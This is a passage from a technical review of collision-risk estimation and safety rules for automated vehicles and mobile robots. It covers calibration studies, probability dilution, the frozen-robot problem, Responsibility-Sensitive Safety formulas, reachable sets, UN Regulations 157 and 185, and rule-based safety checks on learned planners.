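A new training objective that penalises the mismatch directly reduced the 11% to about 6%. The planning gains described earlier varied between sites. At one crowded site, a simulated robot using another predictor completed 85% of its runs instead of 71%. At a second site, calibration improved for all four predictors, but the robot completed slightly fewer runs with three of them. Calibration was also worse at sites left out of the training data. Even with the new objective, the newest predictor's average gap between stated and observed confidence rose from about 6 to 15 percentage points at those sites.

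For vehicles, detailed figures come from simulation. Li, Que and colleagues (2026), in *CoSel*, built a system for CARLA that combines the car's own detections with those of roadside sensors and of other vehicles. For each candidate path, it calculates

P(safe) = Π [(1 − e) + e × Σ P(mode) × s(mode)].

Here e is the probability that a detected road user exists, and s is 1 if the path avoids that road user in a given mode and 0 if it doesn't. The product has one factor for each detected road user. Suppose a car certainly exists and has a 20% chance of being in the way, and a pedestrian has a 50% chance of existing and, if real, a 40% chance of being in the way. The pedestrian's overall chance of being in the way is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, so the path is safe with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, and the risk is 36%. CoSel normally follows its planner's choice if the risk is at most 30%, and otherwise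 looks for a safer candidate.

To check these risks, the researchers compared about 89,000 simple test paths with the recorded movements of other road users. The calculated risk was too high in the middle range. With the car's own detections and the roadside sensors, a predicted risk of 35% corresponded to an observed frequency of 24%, and 75% corresponded to 57%. The 30% limit on calculated risk therefore corresponded to an actual risk of about 20%.

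At the bottom of the scale, the calculated risk was instead too low. When the system used only the car's own detections, 7.1% of the paths with a calculated risk of zero hit something. Roadside sensors reduced this to 2.9%, and all sources together reduced it to 2.4%. The formula leaves out road users that no sensor has detected, so the calculated risk can be zero even when a pedestrian is hidden behind a kiosk. In a related test, 2.8% of the zero-risk paths hit something when the system used forecasts, and 1.8% still did when the researchers replaced the forecasts with the road users' true movements. Most of the hits therefore came from something other than forecast errors, presumably missed detections.

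The 7.1% isn't a crash rate, because the test paths ran straight ahead at constant speed and the recorded road users couldn't react. When CoSel drove 85 simulated routes with the help of roadside sensors, it had 31 collisions with other road users. In 27 of them, the estimated risk of the planner's choice had exceeded the limit during the three seconds before the collision. In the other four, the estimated risk stayed between zero and 24%, and in three of those the car drove into a pedestrian.

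A stricter limit would have given more warning but also more false alarms. Li and colleagues replayed 11 scenarios in which the planner alone hit someone. A limit of 30% raised the alarm before contact in nine of them, and a limit of 10% did so in all 11. In scenarios without any conflict, the 10% limit raised false alarms at 11.4% of the steps, compared with 5.4% for the 30% limit.

Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, made the uncertainty estimates wrong on purpose. They simulated a small robot driving down a corridor among pedestrians. Its planner combined two bell curves, one for where each pedestrian would be and one for where the robot itself was, and the researchers made each of them too narrow or too wide. These are the results for the most crowded corridor:

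| Pedestrian forecasts | Robot's own position | Average predicted risk | Time steps too close | Runs completed | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | Too narrow | 0.09% | 4.8% | 88% | 0.80 m/s |
| Too narrow | Too wide | 0.04% | 5.3% | 47% | 0.80 m/s |
| Too wide | Too narrow | 1.59% | 4.1% | 95% | 0.72 m/s |
| Too wide | Too wide | 0.76% | 4.8% | 67% | 0.80 m/s |

When both estimates were too narrow, the robot came too close to someone about 50 times as often as its planner predicted. The planner's predictions had a logarithmic score of 1.04, where lower is better. This was worse than the score of about 0.19 it would have received for predicting the observed average of 4.8% at every step.

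The predicted risk was too low even in the rows with wide forecasts, partly because the planner and the evaluation used different areas. The planner calculated the risk for a square with sides of 0.8 metres, while the evaluation counted every moment when the centres of the robot and a pedestrian were within 0.8 metres of each other, an area about three times as large. This could account for the shortfall in the third row but not the one in the first. Serfling and colleagues also cite several earlier studies that found the opposite, with collisions much rarer than the planner's limit allowed.

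### Why a wider forecast can lower the calculated risk

A wider bell curve for the other car's position is also a flatter one, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. Assuming that the car could be almost anywhere therefore gives each individual spot less probability, even though the assumption seems safe. Suppose a collision occurs if the other car comes within 1 metre of the ego vehicle at a certain moment. The table gives the calculated risk for two paths, one straight through the other car's expected position and one that passes 3 metres from it.

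| Standard deviation of the forecast | Path through the expected position | Path 3 m away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 86% | less than 0.01% |
| 1 m | 39% | 1.1% |
| 3 m | 5.4% | 3.3% |
| 10 m | 0.5% | 0.5% |

At first, assuming more spread makes the planner more careful, because the calculated risk of the path 3 metres away rises. Beyond a certain point, the calculated risk falls both for that path and for the one straight through the place where the other car is most likely to be. With a risk limit of 2%, a planner that assumes a standard deviation of 10 metres would accept the path straight through. This is called *probability dilution*.

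If the standard deviation is 10 metres, a risk of 0.5% is correct, although waiting for a better forecast may still be wise. But inflating the standard deviation as a precaution is dangerous. If the true value is 1 metre and the planner uses 10, it calculates a risk of 0.5% when the actual risk is 39%.

Serfling and colleagues see dilution in the last two rows of their results. When they made the second estimate too wide as well, the predicted risk halved, the robot sped up, and it completed 67% of its runs instead of 95%. Dilution explains this well but may not be the only cause. The setting that widened the robot's position estimate also changed how the robot located itself, which could have made it steer worse. In the least crowded corridor, the same change made the robot faster and it spent less time too close to people, so the harm appeared only in crowds.

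Conformal margins aren't subject to dilution. Larger past errors always produce a wider margin, and a wider margin always keeps the vehicle further away.

### When every path looks unsafe

Wide margins, in turn, can leave the vehicle nowhere to go, which is called the "frozen robot" problem. Suppose the ego vehicle is 5 metres long and wants to merge into a 20-metre gap between two cars. With a margin of 3 metres at each end, it has 9 metres to spare. With a margin of 8 metres at each end, it would need 21 metres, so the planner rejects the gap. If every gap is about that long, the vehicle waits indefinitely, even though most merges would have gone well.

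Margins grow with the length of the forecast. In the CoSel tests, the error of the closest mode averaged 0.5 metres over the first two seconds but reached 2 metres after four seconds, more than half the width of a lane. By then, the modes near a junction together covered much of the road, so avoiding all of them would have eliminated most candidate paths except stopping.

Lindemann and colleagues reduce the problem by replanning at every step. The margin around a car four seconds away is wide, but by the time the automated vehicle gets close, the forecast covers only a second and the margin has shrunk. Replanning helps only if the vehicle can set off before its whole path is clear. Liang and colleagues instead adjust the confidence level until a path exists. A vehicle that finds no path at 95% confidence might find one at 80%. Lowering the confidence level keeps the vehicle moving but weakens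 the guarantee where traffic is densest.

CoSel accepts a candidate path that keeps the vehicle moving if the vehicle could still brake safely after the next 0.4 seconds, even when driving the whole path would be too risky. Like the contingency planner, it keeps a separate continuation for stopping. The vehicle got stuck or ran out of time on 18 of the 85 routes with this rule, and on 30 without it.

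Too much caution can slow a vehicle without bringing it to a complete stop. In Serfling and colleagues' corridor with medium traffic, the robot with wide forecasts and a narrow estimate of its own position completed 99% of its runs, but it took 63 seconds on average to travel 36 metres. The other three versions took 44 to 46 seconds.

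## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: assuming bounds on behaviour in place of probabilities

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) assumes limits on what other drivers may reasonably do, whereas conformal margins and the forecasts they surround depend on records of how people have driven. An automated vehicle that follows RSS stays far enough behind the car ahead to stop in time even if that car brakes as hard as the assumed limit allows, so it doesn't have to estimate whether the car will brake.

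Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, introduced RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They argued that proving safety statistically is impractical. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, so to show that an automated vehicle is a thousand times safer, a company would need to drive it about 30 billion miles, and start again after every change to the planner. Simulation doesn't solve this, because a simulator that reproduces how people respond to one planner may be wrong about how they respond to the next. The researchers therefore wanted rules that engineers could prove a planner follows.

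RSS aims to ensure that the automated vehicle never causes a collision. No rule can prevent every collision, since a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop other cars from steering into it. RSS turns the legal duty of care into formulas for five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take the right of way by force, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another.

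### The following distance

For two cars in one lane, the rear car must keep at least this distance from the front car:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f. The formula describes an emergency in which the front car brakes at b_max, the hardest braking the rule allows for. The rear car has a response time ρ, during which it may still be accelerating at rate a. It then brakes at b_min, the least braking it can be relied on to achieve.

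The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. By then its speed has risen to v_r + ρ·a, and the third term is its braking distance from that speed. The last term, the front car's braking distance, is subtracted because the front car also moves forward before it stops. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with ρ = 1 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The minimum safe distance is then 20 + 1.5 + 66.1 − 25, or about 63 metres. The usual two-second gap is only 40 metres at this speed.

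Comparing where the two cars stop is enough to tell whether they collide. Once the front car is slower than the rear car, it stays slower because it brakes harder. The gap then shrinks until both have stopped, so if any gap remains at that point, the cars never touched.

The result depends heavily on the assumed limits:

| Change from the example | Required distance |
|---|---|
| None | 63 m |
| Rear car doesn't accelerate while responding | 45 m |
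| Response time of 0.5 s | 43 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 41 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 68 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 88 m |

In the assumed emergency, the driver with the two-second gap would hit the front car at about 13 m/s. But if that driver held a steady speed for the first second and then braked at 6 m/s², their car would stop with 12 metres to spare. Much of the 63 metres covers the unlikely case in which all the worst-case assumptions hold at once.

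### Proper response

When the distance falls below d, RSS classes the situation as dangerous and prescribes a *proper response*. During the response time, the rear car may do anything within its acceleration limit. After that, it must brake at b_min or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. If it stops too close, it must stay stopped.

The proof that this works is by induction. A drive starts in a safe situation. Whenever the situation becomes dangerous, the proper response restores a safe one without a collision, so the same argument applies to the next dangerous moment. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, to confirm the result for cars in one lane.

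The safe sideways distance is defined similarly. It allows for both cars drifting towards each other during the response time, then stopping the drift with some room left. A situation is dangerous only if the cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the distance that became unsafe last determines the response. If one car was following another, the rear car must brake. If they were side by side, each must stop moving towards the other, so a driver who cuts in too close has broken the rule.

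The vehicle applies these rules to each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest limit on its acceleration. The rules never require it to speed up for one car and brake for another, so it doesn't need to consider combinations of manoeuvres, whereas the branching planners did.

### Right of way

At a junction, a car without priority is safe if it can still stop before entering the other car's route. It may also enter first if the car with priority could stop behind it, which, with the limits from the example, takes an oncoming car 38 metres at 25 mph and 74 metres at 40 mph. If neither condition holds, the crossing is still safe if the two cars can't reach the same point at the same time, whatever they do within their limits.

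Priority doesn't entitle a car to drive into someone. A driver with a green light must brake, if there is room, for a car stuck in the junction on a red light.

The bus that the Google car struck in 2016 was travelling at 6.7 m/s, for which the formula gives about 20 metres. A planner following RSS would have checked whether the bus had room to stop, instead of predicting whether its driver would yield. The planner would still have relied on the driver to brake when necessary.

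Under RSS's rules for pedestrians, a car can injure someone without being held responsible. For example, a car with a green light may drive at normal speed past a pedestrian waiting at a red light. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, RSS doesn't hold the car responsible.

### Avoiding every place another car could reach

*Reachable-set* methods also replace probabilities with limits, but they calculate every position another vehicle could occupy at each moment. In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (2014), Althoff and Dolan treat a plan as safe if the area the automated vehicle occupies never overlaps the area others might occupy. They demonstrated the method in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. Their sets cover the other vehicles, unlike the reachability-based branching planner described earlier, which computes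 where the ego vehicle can go.

Suppose a car at 15 m/s can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate at 3 m/s². After one second it will be between 11 and 16.5 metres ahead of where it is now, a range of 5.5 metres. After two seconds the range is 22 metres, and after three it is 44. If the car may also change lanes, the positions it could reach soon fill the road.

Researchers therefore exclude movements that would break the traffic rules. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* calls the resulting guarantee *legal safety*, meaning that the automated vehicle causes no accident as long as other road users follow the traffic rules. The method checks each plan before the vehicle carries it out and supplies a fallback manoeuvre for critical situations.

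*Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) groups reachable sets with RSS, since both leave out behaviour for which the other driver would be solely to blame. The main difference is that RSS has a short formula for each pair of cars and a fixed response, while reachable sets can handle unusual road shapes and let the planner use any free space.

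### Who chooses the limits

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the limits, because no calculation can settle how much caution is reasonable. If b_max is very large, the vehicle treats every car ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic can't flow. If b_max is too small, the proof covers too few real emergencies.

The engineering association IEEE published a standard on such assumptions, IEEE 2846, in 2022. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) says the standard defines a minimum set of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users, based on how they move, such as their speed and braking. A developer must therefore consider how hard the car ahead might brake, but still has to choose the braking rate to assume.

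IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024) describes ways to choose these numbers, update them as a situation develops and validate them. The working group states that following it doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system. The standard is still active, and IEEE lists a 2025 amendment.

UN Regulation 157 does set numbers. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways and similar roads until they prompt the driver to take over. It came into force in January 2021, and the treaty record (United Nations, 2020) lists 57 parties. The version in *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h and added rules for lane changes.

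The system must avoid a collision with a car that cuts in if the *time to collision*, meaning the gap divided by the difference in speed, satisfies

time to collision > v_rel/(2 × 6) + 0.35 s.

Here v_rel is the difference in speed in m/s. The first term allows for braking at 6 m/s² until the speeds match, and the 0.35 seconds allow for delay. The measurement starts when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking, and the car's sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that.

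Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s cuts in front of an automated car travelling at 30 m/s. The regulation's threshold is 1.18 seconds, a gap of about 12 metres. With the limits used earlier, RSS would require 143 metres. The regulation assumes that the other car keeps its speed after cutting in, while RSS allows for it braking hard at once. The regulation's figure is also the smallest gap at which the system must avoid a collision, whereas the RSS figure is the distance it should normally keep.

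More generally, the system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The regulation describes two models of a competent and careful driver to decide what is preventable. One uses a distance formula similar to RSS's, but assumes a response time of 0.75 seconds, no acceleration while responding, and braking of at most 7 m/s² by the other car. For two cars at 20 m/s, this model starts to brake gently when the gap falls below about 40 metres. The RSS example gave 63 metres, and the difference is almost entirely due to the chosen limits.

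If the system detects no car behind it before a lane change, the regulation also requires it to assume that one is just beyond sensor range, travelling at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. The system mustn't force that car to brake harder than 3 m/s² or come within one second's travel. An automated vehicle driving at 100 km/h on a road with a 120 km/h limit therefore needs sensors that cover about 66 metres behind it. Where there is no speed limit, as on parts of the German motorway network, the assumed 160 km/h raises this to about 81 metres. A car legally driving there at 200 km/h would require about 168 metres, so the regulation's assumption doesn't cover all lawful driving.

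Such numbers are partly negotiated. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* lists a German paper on the reasons for the cut-in requirements and a competing set of criteria from OICA, the carmakers' international association. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) criticises the regulation for describing its test scenarios with fixed sets of parameters without checking whether they represent real traffic.

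### The UN rules for driverless vehicles in 2026

In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Draft UN Regulation 185, which contains the rules for approving vehicles, will take effect in January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months of a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026).

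The new rules put more weight on how a manufacturer manages safety. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a *safety case*, in which the manufacturer must demonstrate that its system poses no unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a related proposal for a global technical regulation, which requires virtual, track and road tests, and monitoring once the vehicles are in service. This approach suits systems that drive in cities, where a single cut-in formula would cover few of the situations they meet, but it lets manufacturers and the authorities that assess them choose more of the limits.

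### Limits are forecasts too

Setting b_max at 8 m/s² amounts to predicting that the car ahead won't brake harder than that. This prediction is sometimes wrong, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves assume braking of 10 m/s² in an example about motorway driving. Finding out how often real drivers exceed a limit requires measuring how they brake, which brings back the statistics RSS was meant to avoid.

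A limit on drivers' behaviour requires much less information than a full forecast. The vehicle needs to know only how hard drivers brake at most, not whether a particular driver will brake in the next second. Regulators can publish that maximum, and researchers can check it against recorded braking.

A small error in one limit also needn't cause a crash. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² when the rule assumed 8, the rear car in the example is 5 metres too close. But the rule's distance includes room for the rear car to accelerate during the response time. If it doesn't accelerate, it needs a gap of only 50 metres and still stops in time.

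*Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (2021) suggests learning from data which actions by other drivers to allow for in each situation. This would make reachable sets less conservative on an ordinary road, but the learned limits, like learned forecasts, could be wrong in unfamiliar scenes.

### Drivers who break the rules

A car that goes straight on from a turn lane at 40 mph, like the Prius in San Francisco, breaks two rules. RSS handles the speeding well because it uses the measured speed of any car it can see. The lane violation is harder to handle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that when another car's route is unknown, the automated vehicle should respond properly to every possible route. If those routes include going straight on, the vehicle must leave room for it, however unlikely it seems. If the software lists only lawful routes, it will miss this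 one, just like a predictor that never considered the manoeuvre.

RSS also requires the automated vehicle to respond when someone else breaks the rules. If another car keeps moving sideways towards it, the automated vehicle must brake or swerve, as long as this doesn't endanger anyone else. To plan the manoeuvre, it assumes that the other car will hold its present acceleration or, if it is braking, come to a stop. So RSS still relies on a very simple forecast when another driver stops behaving as assumed.

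RSS still leaves some accidents in which no one involved is clearly responsible. Suppose an automated vehicle is following a car at a safe distance, and that car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary one. The automated vehicle may have too little room to stop, because it could reasonably assume that the driver ahead was also keeping a safe distance. The driver who swerved broke the rules but isn't part of the collision.

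### When no gap is large enough

A vehicle merging at 20 m/s needs a safe distance both ahead and behind. With the example limits, a vehicle 5 metres long needs a gap of about 130 metres. If the automated vehicle responds in half a second and can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s², it needs only 24 metres ahead. It still needs 63 metres behind because the driver there may be human, so the total gap must be 92 metres. At the same speed, cars following two seconds apart leave a gap of 40 metres.

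The problem remains in slower traffic, where the required gap at 5 m/s is 31 metres and a two-second gap is only 10. People merge into such traffic because another driver makes room. An automated vehicle can also signal and wait for room, but RSS doesn't let it edge into a gap that is still too small.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want to avoid such overcaution. They reject a rule that would allow a lane change only if nobody else had to slow down, because a vehicle that obeyed it would block traffic. They also allow different limits for robots and humans, and for wet and dry roads. Both choices help, but the calculation shows that merging in dense traffic is practical only if the limits are much less strict than in the example.

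*A Negotiation-based Right-of-way Assignment Strategy to Ensure Traffic Safety and Efficiency* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2019) compares RSS with a method in which vehicles negotiate who goes first. In numerical experiments, vehicles completed noticeably more lane changes when they negotiated. That supports the concern about lost progress under RSS, though the experiments can't show how often real drivers would cooperate.

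The introduction *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) acknowledges that the rules can reduce comfort, progress and fuel efficiency. It suggests accounting for turn signals and adapting the rules to different kinds of road and driving cultures. It also describes a version that reduces the distance a vehicle needs by permitting swerving as a proper response. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous test scenarios, notes that steering may avoid a collision that braking alone can't prevent.

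### Probabilities for planning, rules as a last check

A vehicle can use both limits and probabilities. The planner uses forecasts to choose a comfortable and efficient plan, and a separate check blocks any plan that breaks a limit or replaces it with a fallback. Errors in the probabilities then mostly make the trip slower or less comfortable, as long as the limits hold and the check receives correct positions and speeds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues intended a similar division. Their safety rules are for extreme cases, and a good planner should seldom need them.

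The check also has to detect what the planner misses. In the CARLA simulator, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) hid an obstacle in the lane from a learned driving system, which crashed in every run. When a separate safety layer detected the obstacle, the vehicle braked as intended but never completed its route. In another test, on nuPlan, the safety layer passed its information to a planner that could replan early, and the vehicle completed the route in a significant share of runs.

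Larger tests give mixed results on how much safety checks impair driving. *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (Shu, Hong and Guo, 2026) adds simple checks to a learned planner that drives from camera images. The checks stop the vehicle behind a car or a crossing road user, hold it still until the car ahead has moved off, and keep its plan on the road. They are much simpler than RSS but act on the planner in the same way. The first two rows of the table compare the planner with and without the checks in 3,625 simulated scenes, and the last two use 1,000 scenes that the researchers couldn't see in advance.

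| Test and planner | Average score | Distance per incident |
|---|---|---|
| Validation, no checks | 0.936 | 0.79 km |
| Validation, with checks | 0.924 | 0.91 km |
| Hidden test, no checks | 0.921 | 0.83 km |
| Hidden test, with checks | 0.971 | 1.96 km |

The score rewards progress and falls to zero if the vehicle is at fault in a collision or leaves the road. On the validation scenes, the checks reduced the number of scenes with such incidents from 103 to 90, but the vehicle made less progress because it sometimes stood still when a human driver would have set off. On the hidden scenes, both safety and the score improved. Most incidents were exits from the road, and collisions in the validation scenes fell only from 11 to 10, so the results provide little information about errors in forecasting other drivers.

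The researchers recovered much of the lost progress by letting a stationary vehicle creep forward by up to 3.5 metres when a separate detector reported at least 8 metres of free road. Together with a change that helped slowly rolling vehicles accelerate, this raised the average validation score from 0.934 to 0.953 with no additional incidents. It also halved the number of scenes in which a following car ran into the stationary vehicle, although the following cars replayed recordings and couldn't brake for it.

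A check that can only stop the vehicle is therefore not always safe. Cruise's reflexive planner was also a last check, and it stopped the robotaxi in the path of the Prius.
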